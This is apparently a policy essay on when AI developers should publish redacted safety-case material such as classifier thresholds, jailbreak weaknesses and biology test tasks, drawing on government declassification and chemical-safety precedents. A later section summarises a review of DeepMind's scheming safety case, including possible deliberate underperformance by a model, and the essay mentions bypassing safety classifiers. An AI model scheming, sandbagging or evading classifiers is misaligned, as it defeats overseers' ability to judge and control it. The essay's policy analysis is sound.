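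About five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could disclose their involvement and, at their own discretion, share findings, tools and code. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that they could share with a range of recipients, including other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Anthropic said that partners had first asked for confidentiality because they worried that attackers would target them, and that it had changed the terms "as the program has matured".

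Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive arguing that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz reported that he sent the letter on the Monday the news came out, after Anthropic had started to notify partners, so it can't have prompted the decision, though Quartz also described wider pressure from lawmakers and others.

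This supports release without a preset date. A 90-day embargo would have kept the terms in place until July, even though other defenders could already use the findings. The remaining limits are also consistent with release based on triggers. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* noted that partners must still follow responsible-disclosure norms, which include allowing time for patches and withholding details that attackers could weaponise.

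"Matured" is a poor trigger, though, because no outsider could have checked it. The original reason for the secrecy was the partners' fear of attackers, and Anthropic didn't say that fear had gone away. The new terms also allowed partners to speak without requiring it, so a partner could still withhold an embarrassing finding, subject to its other duties.

### Who notices that the event has happened

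The main weakness of release triggers is that the developer usually knows first whether one has fired, and it may gain from staying silent. It knows which classifiers it runs and where, and its staff test rival models and can compare the results with the withheld scores. Outsiders mostly lack this information. If the withheld passage describes a weakness that the developer knew about when it released the model, publishing it could bring bad press or a lawsuit, and the developer loses nothing by delaying.

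The developer could also influence the event that triggers release. If release depended on retiring a classifier, the developer could prevent it by leaving the classifier running on one minor product. It might do this for ordinary reasons, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had. When OpenAI delayed GPT-2 and Anthropic kept the Glasswing terms, each company decided when to lift its own restriction, though there is no sign that either acted to protect itself. In June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic said it would not make models of this capability widely available without "highly robust safeguards", and Anthropic itself would judge how robust they were.

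An outside certifier would help. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose who gets early access to new models, partly so that auditors wouldn't seem at risk of losing access if they shared unflattering results. A reviewer who certifies retirement triggers would face the same problem, since only the developer can show which systems are running. Availability is easier to certify independently, because a reviewer who has the test tasks could try them on public models without further help from the developer.

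Certifiers can be slow, run out of money or never be appointed, so a trigger may never be certified. Supporters of triggers usually respond by pairing each one with a latest date and requiring publication when the first of the two arrives. If a safeguard goes out of use in month 8 and the latest date is month 24, a developer that should publish in month 8 but stays silent can delay publication by at most 16 months. Without the latest date, it could delay indefinitely.

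A time limit brings back some of the arbitrariness that triggers were meant to remove. A shorter limit gives the developer less to gain from staying silent, but makes it more likely that the date arrives while the passage is still dangerous. The developer can set a longer limit than it could with a fixed deadline alone, however, because it expects the trigger to come first in most cases.

### Triggers for the four redactions

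The table applies this to the invented safety case. The periods are illustrative and run from the day the developer publishes the document with its four gaps.

| Redaction | Trigger | Who certifies it | If nobody certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's threshold | No running classifier uses this cut-off or the same scoring scale | An outside reviewer with access to deployment records | The developer publishes it after 12 months |
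| The known weakness | The original method fails on every system that the developer runs or licenses | Outside testers whom the developer names in advance | The developer publishes a description after 12 months and keeps the working examples back |
| The biology test | A model that anyone can download, with its safeguards removed, matches the scores in the safety case and can supply what the tasks contain | Biosecurity specialists who hold a copy of the tasks | The developer publishes the scores after 12 months, and the specialists review the tasks every year |
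| The judgement | The developer publishes the description of the weakness | Nobody needs to, since the event is public | The missing sentence appears after 12 months, with the description |

The trigger for releasing the threshold refers to the scoring scale because a developer might adjust the threshold every few weeks. If each small change counted as retirement, attackers could work out the current threshold from the old ones. The 12-month limit could still force the developer to publish a threshold that is in use, but that's probably tolerable, since an attacker who can send many requests may be able to estimate it anyway.

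For the weakness, the testers have to try the method on every product, including any the developer sells through other companies. They should also try close variants and report how many they tried. If the weakness can't be fixed, the latest release date gives the developer a year to add another safeguard around it before the description is published. Only the sentence about that weakness in the judgement paragraph needs a trigger.

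The biology test is again the hardest to fit. Its scores can be released after a year, because they are of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. The tasks may still be dangerous then, so the table gives them an annual review instead of a latest release date. The specialists could still renew the secrecy every year, much as Navaie's committees could. To prevent automatic renewal, the developer would have to justify keeping the tasks secret each time to someone with the power to refuse.

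## The case for a declassification schedule with exemptions and appeals

Governments declassify documents on a very large scale, and the US rules combine a set date with a test of whether the danger remains. An official who classifies a document also sets its declassification date. An agency that wants to keep the document secret for longer has to request an extension, which a panel with members from other agencies can refuse. The argument for a schedule is that an AI developer should accept similar terms for the misuse details it withholds, but with periods measured in months.

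### How an American secret ends

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. The order was apparently still in force in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* linked to it and described executive orders as almost the only law on classification.

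An official may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods, and the official can identify or describe the damage disclosure would do. The official marks the document with their name or identifier, a concise reason for classifying it, and the date or event that ends the classification. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the period is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. When the date arrives, the classification ends without any further decision. The White House's summary of the changes, *Classified National Security Information*, presented it as a new principle that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

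Records of permanent historical value also have a general age limit. On December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, their classification ends "whether or not the records have been reviewed". A memo from March 2009 would therefore be declassified by the end of 2034 unless the agency obtained an exemption. To get one, it would have to give at least a year's notice, describe the information, explain why it needed more time, and propose a new date or an event that others could verify.

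An agency can claim an exemption on nine grounds, and for each it must show that release would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do the harm in question. One ground covers information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. Another covers current vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure that matter to national security.

Agencies also have fewer acceptable reasons for secrecy as a record gets older. The 2009 memo would normally be declassified by the end of 2059 even if it was exempt at 25 years. After that, the only standard grounds for secrecy are protecting the identity of a human source and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, though an agency can propose others in extraordinary cases. Anything still secret at the end of 2084 is declassified unless the panel approves another exemption.

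Declassification only removes the restriction on a record. Someone still has to publish it, and the US military alone has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A schedule for AI developers would have to require publication on the due date as well as end the secrecy.

### Reviews on request and the appeals panel

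Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document before its declassification date if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it. The agency must declassify whatever no longer meets the standard for classification, though it can turn down a request for anything it has reviewed in the past two years. Some material can't be requested this way, including documents at issue in a pending lawsuit.

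Someone who loses can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Advisor's staff each have a senior official on the panel. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. The panel also rules on exemptions that agencies request, and on challenges from officials with legitimate access to classified information who think it shouldn't be classified. The order encourages such challenges and forbids retribution for them. Anthropic already lets at least 200 employees read its unredacted reports and object to the redactions, but its policy doesn't let them appeal to an outside panel.

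The order also forbids officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. In exceptional cases, a senior official can release information that still qualifies for classification if the public interest outweighs the likely damage.

An agency head who loses before the panel can appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. The President can also release information outside the schedule. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump gave one of his officials that freedom in July 2026, and that a former official worried it could expose cyber exploits or get people killed. Both powers show that a schedule issued by an executive binds only the people below that executive. Likewise,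 an AI company's chief executive could override a schedule that the company adopted for itself.

The UK has a simpler rule. Under the Public Records Act 1958, amended in 2010, government departments must transfer records they select for permanent preservation to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. The limit used to be 30 years, and the change took a decade to phase in from 2013. A department can keep a record longer if a minister approves, on the advice of a council of outside experts. The council's role is only advisory, whereas the American panel's decisions stand unless the President overrules them.

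### Periods of one to five years

Twenty-five years is far too long to withhold material from an AI safety case. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so it would issue 50 to 100 of them before the withheld material in the first became public. US law sets much shorter limits on withholding some information about safety and security.

- **Power grids.** Under the Federal Power Act, as Congress amended it in 2015, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy can restrict access to Critical Electric Infrastructure Information, which covers details that could help someone attack the grid. A restriction lasts for up to five years and lapses unless the agency renews it.
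- **Transport security.** Airport and airline security measures can count as Sensitive Security Information. Section 525 of the Homeland Security appropriations act for 2007 makes such information available on request after three years if it is no longer current. The department can still refuse if it gives a rational reason in writing or another law protects the information.
- **Patents.** Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. In peacetime an order lasts for at most one year. It can be renewed for a year at a time, but only if the agency concerned determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

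Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026) describes a September 2 notice about controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but unclassified material that the government or its contractors hold. The notice instructs agencies to identify "a specific decontrolling date or event" for all of this material and to have a process for challenges.

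These rules show that officials can work with short periods, and the grid rule applies to documents that private utilities have written. But they have no equivalent of the appeals panel. The decision to renew mostly stays with officials on the side that wanted the secrecy, so an annual renewal can become a formality. The schedule proposed for AI would combine these short periods with the independent decision maker in the classification rules.

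### The chemical plants of 1999

The closest precedent for withholding a safety document to prevent misuse concerns chemical plants. The US Clean Air Act requires any plant that holds more than a set quantity of an extremely hazardous substance to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The first plans were due in June 1999. Each plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, which estimates what would happen outside the plant if the chemical escaped, in the worst case and in less extreme ones. The main result is the radius of the plant's "vulnerable zone", the circle around it where people might suffer serious short-term harm.

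The plans were meant to be public, partly so that neighbours would press plants to become safer. But an online database of worst-case scenarios would let a terrorist compare plants across the country and choose the deadliest target. EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* (1999) attributed the new limits on access to fear of such attacks.

The U.S. *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which became law on August 5, 1999, exempted the analyses from freedom of information requests for one year. During that year the government had to assess how much posting the analyses online would raise the risk of terrorism, and how far publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents. It then had to issue rules that minimised the risks of both terrorism and accidents.

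If the government didn't issue the rules on time, the exemption would lapse, along with the ban on officials disclosing the analyses. Congress had therefore given the agencies that wanted secrecy a strong reason to finish their work. Officials who broke the ban faced fines of up to $1 million in total for a calendar year, but not prison.

The public could get some of the information before the year was up. Within 180 days, each plant had to hold a public meeting to discuss its plan and summarize its consequence analysis. Small businesses could post a summary instead, and the plants with the least hazardous processes were exempt. Owners then had to certify to the director of the FBI that they had done this. The EPA also had to release the analyses in a form that didn't identify the plants, and to set up a system through which qualified researchers, including some from public interest groups,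 could see the full versions but not pass them on. A plant's owner could still publish its own analysis.

EPA and DOJ issued the final rule on August 4, 2000, the day before the act's first anniversary. In a fact sheet named after the act, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), the agencies judged that public access would encourage plants to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an online database would raise the risk of deliberate releases. They also noted that one successful attack could do more damage than many accidents.

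The agencies therefore split up the information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) requires at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors who show photo identification can read the analyses of up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the United States, as well as those that affect the area where they live or work. They can take handwritten notes but can't photocopy or remove anything. Less sensitive details, such as the wind speed a plant assumed, can go online. Anyone can also enter an address into an online system and learn whether it might lie in a vulnerable zone, though the system doesn't name the plant.

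This was a thoughtful compromise, but few people seem to use it. EPA's *Proposed Information Collection Request* (2025) counts 55 reading rooms and estimates 377 respondents a year under the rule, including state and local agencies. Even if all of them went to a reading room, the rooms would average about seven visitors each a year.

The one-year exemption also became a lasting one. The restrictions were still in force in August 2026, and they set no age at which an analysis becomes freely available, even if the plant has since closed. Congress did require the President to re-evaluate the rules within six years and to explain any decision to leave them unchanged, but that is a much weaker duty than justifying secrecy for each document. The act's deadline forced the government to make a decision only about the whole class of documents.

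Reading rooms would suit only some of an AI developer's redactions. They work for chemical plants because the main danger comes from compiling thousands of analyses, and a limit of ten a month makes that slow. But a visitor could memorise a classifier's threshold, which is a single number, or write down a jailbreak, which may be only a paragraph. Supervised reading by qualified researchers would make more sense for the biology test because it is longer and more technical, although they too could remember a dangerous answer.

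### Why supporters prefer a schedule

The strongest argument for a schedule is that it releases redacted material even if nobody acts. Under Anthropic's current rules, a redacted passage stays redacted by default. With a release trigger, it stays redacted until someone notices the event and certifies it. With a schedule, it comes out on the due date unless the developer makes a case for keeping it secret. It makes sense for the developer to have to make that case, because the developer has the evidence.

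The argument also rests on who decides. A developer that wants to hide an awkward judgement can probably find a safety reason for doing so, and may sincerely believe it. Someone who didn't write the passage and wouldn't be embarrassed by it is more likely to notice that the reason is weak.

A schedule can also treat passages differently, which a fixed deadline can't. The developer can publish the reasoning behind a deployment on the due date and request more time only for the details that still need to be withheld. The schedule accepts fewer grounds for exemption as material ages, so an exemption justified in the first year doesn't automatically carry over to the third.

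US experience with declassification gives this argument some support. President Clinton introduced automatic declassification in 1995. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) reported that agencies were declassifying a fairly large percentage of the records they reviewed, many of which had sat in vaults for years. But they had exempted many high-level documents, which are probably the ones historians and journalists most want. An AI developer might similarly release old test settings but request exemptions for its executives' reasoning. The ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment is meant to stop this, but enforcing it requires a panel that can read the disputed passage and refuse the exemption.

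Vague grounds for exemption would weaken the schedule further. The Knight First Amendment Institute complains that most classification decisions are subjective, and that the CIA often insists on withholding documents that the State Department was willing to release. It wants Congress to require a strict definition of "damage to the national security". "Public safety", one of Anthropic's four grounds for redaction, is at least as broad.

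One reason to expect an AI schedule to run more smoothly than the government's is that it would involve far fewer decisions. The institute cites 49 million derivative classification decisions (those that reuse already classified information) in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. Anthropic publishes two to four Risk Reports a year. If, for illustration, each had 20 redactions and the company asked for exemptions for a quarter of them, a panel would have 10 to 20 cases a year. A small staff could manage even ten times as many.

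### A schedule for the four redactions

A simple way to adapt the American periods is to divide them by 25. The ten-year default becomes about five months, and the limits of 25, 50 and 75 years become 12, 24 and 36 months. The one-year notice period would become about two weeks, which is too short to judge a biosecurity question, so the developer could instead have to apply three months ahead.

When the developer of the biology chat model publishes the safety case, it would record the reason for each of the four redactions and an end date or event no more than 12 months away. After five months, it would publish any passage that had no end date or event. The developer would have to apply for any exemption by month 9, and at month 12 it would publish everything the panel hadn't exempted. The table gives the likely outcomes.

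| Redaction | End date or event set at publication | Likely decision at month 12 | Likely decision at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's threshold | The developer stops using the scoring scale | Exempt only if the threshold is still in use and secrecy still protects it | Release |
| The known weakness | Outside testers confirm the fix | Exempt if there is no fix, though the panel could order a general description | Release, unless the developer shows that the case is extraordinary |
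| The biology test | Month 5 for the scores, month 12 for the tasks | Release the scores, exempt the dangerous tasks | Exempt only the tasks that contain key steps towards a weapon |
| The judgement | None needed, except for the sentence about the weakness | Release the sentence if the description of the weakness is public | Release |

The American order requires officials to indicate which portions of a document are classified and which are not, so they can't normally keep a whole page secret because of one line. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to publish the judgement paragraph on the first day, leaving out only the sentence about the weakness.

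A known weakness is harder to handle. If the developer still has no fix after two years, it must either publish or persuade the panel that its case is extraordinary. Persuading the panel would require admitting to outsiders that it had kept a model on sale for two years with a known weakness in its safeguards. That admission might speed up the repair more than the threat of publication would, because the panel could ask why the repair had taken so long and what else the developer had tried.

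The tasks in the biology test could remain secret for years, but the developer would need the panel's approval again at month 36 and every 12 months after that. The original order lets officials keep key design concepts of weapons classified without a fixed declassification date, so a developer could argue for the same treatment. But an annual decision takes little work when only a few tasks are left, and specialists may find that some have become standard textbook material.

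After 25 years, US agencies can still withhold information that would "assist in the development, production, or use" of weapons of mass destruction. If a developer copied that phrase into its own weapons exemption, it could claim that the threshold and the weakness also assist weapon makers, since both help someone get past the classifier and obtain dangerous answers. Three of the four redactions would then fall under the longest-lasting exemption. The developer's rules should therefore separate information about making a weapon from information about defeating a safeguard, because the latter mostly stops mattering once nobody uses the safeguard.

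Releasing a document online is also harder to reverse than releasing a paper file. Under the American order, an agency can reclassify a document after its official release only if, among other things, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Nobody can recover a safety case that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason for the panel to review risky passages before the due date, even when the developer hasn't asked for an exemption.

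### Who would hear the appeals

Nobody currently has the job of hearing appeals against redactions in AI safety cases. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it doesn't cover a safety case that a company writes for its own purposes. The order's appeals panel therefore has no power over Anthropic's redactions, and a citizen can't ask it to review them.

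Some evidence in future safety cases might fall under the order, however. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the government is setting up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of advanced models. A developer that relied on a classified result in its safety case couldn't publish that passage after 12 months, even if its own schedule required it. The framework for working with developers is voluntary, and the order bars using its text to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This wouldn't necessarily prevent the creation of a panel to rule on redactions, since such a panel isn't a licensing office, but Congress or a state legislature would have to create the panel for it to have legal force.

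A government agency would have the clearest authority. The grid rules already let federal officials decide how long a utility's documents stay restricted, and the EPA could open its reading rooms because plants had to send it their plans. A law could similarly require developers to file the full safety case with an agency that would decide on exemptions. But the agency would need expertise in both biology and AI safeguards, and its staff, like the developer, might prefer secrecy because they are unlikely to be blamed for withholding a passage.

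Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could hear appeals, but it would be ruling on the secrecy of decisions made under directors it helped choose. Other developers would need to find or create an equivalent body.

METR is another candidate, but so far Anthropic has been able to redact METR's reviews. An appeals reviewer would need the power to order publication over the company's objection. A reviewer that depends on developers for access to their next models might hesitate to use that power.

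The closest equivalent to the American panel would be a standing body that several developers fund jointly. It could include biosecurity specialists, security researchers and someone to represent the public, such as a former judge. The developer whose passage is under review could have a single vote, as the CIA does. Staff of rival companies should not sit on the panel, because they would learn how a competitor's safeguards work.

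The panel would also need a way to enforce its decisions. If it could only send a ruling to the developer, the chief executive could ignore it and the passage would stay hidden. When the developer publishes the redacted text, it could give the panel a sealed copy of the full text and a contractual right to release any passage whose exemption has expired or been rejected.

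## Two objections to delayed release: never publish, and publish at once

A review panel can release a passage on time only if people accept that it should eventually be published and will still be useful then. Some critics want certain passages kept secret permanently. Others want everything published at launch and do not accept that a passage will still be useful after a delay.

### Why some details might have to stay secret

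If a task in the biology test contains the correct answer to a hard step in making a weapon, the answer will still be correct in twenty years, when more people may have the equipment to use it. On this view, the age of such a passage should not affect whether to publish it.

Publishing a dangerous passage is also harder to undo than withholding a harmless one. A developer can release the harmless passage a month later, with only a month's delay for the public. Once it publishes a dangerous passage, it can delete its own file but not the copies other people have made, a worry that also drove the dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu experiments.

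Promising a release date creates another problem, because it lets someone who wants a withheld passage wait for it. Otherwise they would have to steal it or work it out, which is expensive and may get them caught. They would also learn from the dates which documents contain something worth waiting for. A government weapons programme, or a small group in no hurry, loses little by waiting a few years.

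### Nuclear secrets without a release date

US law already treats Restricted Data, its term for secret information related to nuclear weapons, this way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets no age at which the data become public. Under the act, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, officials must keep the data under continuous review and release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, the Energy and Defense departments decide together, and the President settles any disagreement.

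The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that Restricted Data "is never automatically declassified due to its sensitivity", so the 25-year limit on other government secrets doesn't apply to it.

Other rules reflect how hard it is to take back a release. One provision, reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires a plan for checking records page by page for nuclear data before ordinary declassification, unless the records are highly unlikely to contain any. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* require officials to report whether any accidental releases occurred in the previous quarter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), leaked information stayed classified, and people with authorised access were not allowed to confirm its accuracy, although a sufficiently credible leak obliged a senior official to consider declassifying it.

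The U.S. Code allows the government to restrict the spread of some weapons information even after declassifying it. The government may do this only where the spread could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public health and safety or to national defence.

In the 1990s, under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, the same department also declassified some of its information, including the existence of underground nuclear tests the government had never announced. It then proposed new procedures in the Department of Energy's *Information Classification* and adopted a final rule in December 1997. The rule let members of the public complain about classification policy, and let people challenge particular decisions or propose information for release. Like the ordinary system, the rules, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), banned using secrecy to prevent embarrassment.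 They also forbade officials to withhold information that concerned only the environment or the health and safety of workers and the public.

This case shows that a whole subject need not stay secret just because part of it is deadly. A bomb maker learns almost nothing from knowing that a test took place, but might learn a lot from the design of the device. Officials could disclose the test and keep the design secret only because they considered each piece of information separately.

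The openness programme is weaker evidence for release dates because it didn't set any. A duty of continuous review lets officials open secrets but gives them little incentive to do so, and the programme's institutions didn't last. In May 2006 the Energy Secretary abolished the board that included a panel advising on openness, and the department didn't revive the panel when the board returned in 2010. In 2018 the department dropped an annual report on its classification decisions, saying it had received only one request for the report since 1997.

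### What irreversibility justifies

Supporters of delayed release can accept that publication is irreversible and still reject permanent secrecy, because waiting lets them learn more before they decide.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a passage today would be worth 10 units to the public but has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 units, so the developer should withhold it. Suppose also that in a year specialists will be able to tell whether the passage is dangerous, and that publishing it then would be worth only 6 units because the evidence is older. Waiting a year and publishing only if the passage is safe has an expected value of 0.95 × 6, or 5.7 units, which is better than the zero units from never publishing.

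The specialists will sometimes be wrong, however. If they clear more than about 11% of the dangerous passages, the expected harm exceeds the benefit and permanent secrecy is better. If the possible harm is 100,000 units instead of 1,000, that threshold falls to about one dangerous passage in 900, and few people would trust any panel to be that reliable. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait and review again in most cases. It is a reason for permanent secrecy only when the possible harm is so large that no reviewer is reliable enough.

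How well this reply works depends on which of the four redactions from the biology chat model is at stake.

The objection that material should be published at once succeeds for the classifier's threshold once the developer has retired the scoring scale. The possible harm is modest and specialists can check the facts, so the risk of a serious mistake is small.

The reply mostly works for the known weakness once outside testers have confirmed the fix. But the same kind of request may get past another company's classifier, which the developer can't repair. The developer would need to tell its competitors about the method privately and give them time to test their own safeguards before publishing it. If all classifiers of that type shared the weakness, the critics would be right to oppose any fixed release date.

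The critics are right about the dangerous tasks in the biology test. The harm could be enormous and the information may never go out of date, so no realistic panel is accurate enough to justify a promise to release them. The nuclear approach suits these tasks better than a schedule, because it requires officials to keep reviewing the material without committing them to release any of it, and it gives an attacker no date to wait for. The yearly panel review would still be needed, since a general duty to review can lapse in practice.

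The argument for permanent secrecy doesn't touch the judgement paragraph, apart from the sentence about the weakness.

### Readers who promise to keep the secret

People who favour permanent secrecy usually want confidential readers, not just the developer, to judge the withheld material. Belfield (2025) explains in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to give trusted actors, including their home governments, more detailed information that they couldn't publish.

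Confidential readers can check the withheld evidence before a model goes on sale and tell the public whether it supports the developer's conclusion, but they can't share the evidence itself. Anyone who distrusts the readers, or would have asked a different question, therefore can't check it.

The readers could also leak the material. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with access to safety classifiers could learn how to bypass them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. They think developers can probably manage this risk with measures such as controlled interfaces, audit trails and document rooms on the developer's premises.

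### Why others want the evidence before deployment

A developer writes a safety case to help it decide whether to deploy a model. A critic who finds a flaw before that decision can stop the launch or get the developer to add a safeguard. If the critic sees the evidence a year later, the public has already been exposed to the risk for a year, and if the model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw it. Supporters of immediate publication add that a developer will probably write a more careful safety case if it expects outsiders to read it soon.

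Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policy should often favour disclosure to the public over disclosure to officials alone, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms. California's governor had requested the report after vetoing an AI safety bill. They list safety cases among the things developers should be open about, because these show how developers justify their decisions. They also cite a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures to reduce them.

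They expect disclosure to change how companies compete, because a company that cuts corners will stand out if everyone can see and check each company's safety measures. They also think outsiders would bring far more people and a wider range of backgrounds to the work than a developer's own staff and contractors could.

The same report acknowledges that openness can conflict with security and competition, and says that in some cases it may be right to inform only a government agency or a trusted auditor. It treats transparency as a means to accountability, and says transparency often needs independent checking to work. Its argument therefore supports publishing as much as possible at launch, but doesn't settle whether to publish a jailbreak.

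### What critics found in Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

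Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed the argument from outside the company. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. Their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification of the main claim at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from other safety-critical industries that requires reviewers to look for doubts that could overturn each step, and they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

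Some of the reviewers' objections were to the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose a definition, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind said the case applied to internal deployment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

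They also attacked the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. Neither accident involved concealment. A single change reached an important system and ordinary controls failed to stop it, so a model with similar access might not need to be very stealthy.

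The reviewers' last main criticism was of the tests. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

Barrett and his co-authors praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and making its tests public. They wrote that this disclosure had made their analysis possible and that other developers should do the same. This is direct evidence for publishing at once, since a redacted safety case would have given them much less to work on. The safety case concerned scheming, though, so DeepMind didn't risk publishing details that could help someone build a weapon.

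The dates support the objection less well. The review came out in April 2026, about ten months after Google's June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Publishing at launch let outsiders criticise the argument, but the criticism came too late for the launch. To get criticism in time, a developer would have to publish the safety case weeks or months before releasing the model.

The review took about four person-months, so six people working full time might finish in three weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. According to Semafor, the White House has asked for 30 days before release to assess the most powerful models, and such a review could fit into that time. But outside evaluators have often had much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

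Delayed release would be slower still. If a developer published a withheld passage after 12 months and reviewers needed another three, their criticism would arrive in month 15. By then, a company that issued reports as often as Anthropic does would have published two to five more reports.

### How exceptions can hide weak reasoning

Developers may also use exceptions meant for dangerous or valuable information to hide poor arguments. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examined draft laws in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would all require developers to publish their safety plans but allow them to redact trade secrets. Almost any information can count as a trade secret if it has commercial value because a company keeps it confidential. If a developer invented an efficient test that a rival could copy after learning its basic idea,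 the developer could legally remove the whole test from the public document.

Hattingh is also concerned about redactions that a company could defend but a court would reject. Usually nobody knows whether something qualifies as a trade secret until a court rules, so a company has good reason to claim that it does. Martinez (2025), who worries that California's SB 53 might expose too many trade secrets, says the law as enacted still allows redactions necessary to protect them.

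Hattingh proposed that developers not be allowed to use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and that the state be able to examine and contest redactions. But he would still let developers withhold information to protect public safety or national security, so his proposal wouldn't force them to publish any of the misuse details at launch. It might encourage a developer to describe an embarrassing trade secret as a safety risk, which makes the power to contest redactions the more important of the two changes for this purpose.

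Requiring developers to publish everything immediately may also be unconstitutional. Musser (2026) warned that forcing them to disclose trade secrets to the public could violate the US Constitution, and noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued to stop a California law on training data.

Hattingh's discussion of an older case suggests that these limits matter for delayed release too. The Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data about pesticides made by Monsanto. The government could not publish data that Monsanto had supplied under a promise of secrecy, because that would take the company's property. It could publish data supplied after it stopped making that promise. A legislature that wants developers to release their redactions after a year should therefore say so before developers file anything. If it promises secrecy now and sets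 a release date later, companies may have a right to the secrecy they expected.

### Partial disclosure through embedded evaluators

Developers have several options between publishing nothing and publishing everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal that would give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, including safety cases and unredacted reports. The proposal distinguishes four levels of public disclosure.

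1. The public learns nothing, not even that an assessment took place.
2. The evaluators announce the purpose and dates of the assessment but none of the findings.
3. They publish a summary of the scope, the main findings, the access they had and their recommendations.
4. They publish a detailed report that also explains their methods, evidence and reasoning.

The first level, secrecy, protects the developer most but puts no public pressure on it to fix anything. An announcement without findings may mislead people into thinking the developer passed. A summary gives readers the evaluators' conclusions, but not enough detail to check them. A detailed report lets readers check the conclusions, but it takes more work and carries a greater risk of exposing a weakness.

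Charnock, Williams and their co-authors recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information within narrow limits, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, though the evaluators could still disclose the purpose and dates of the evaluation. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would let them suppress the reports the public most needs. In an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms.

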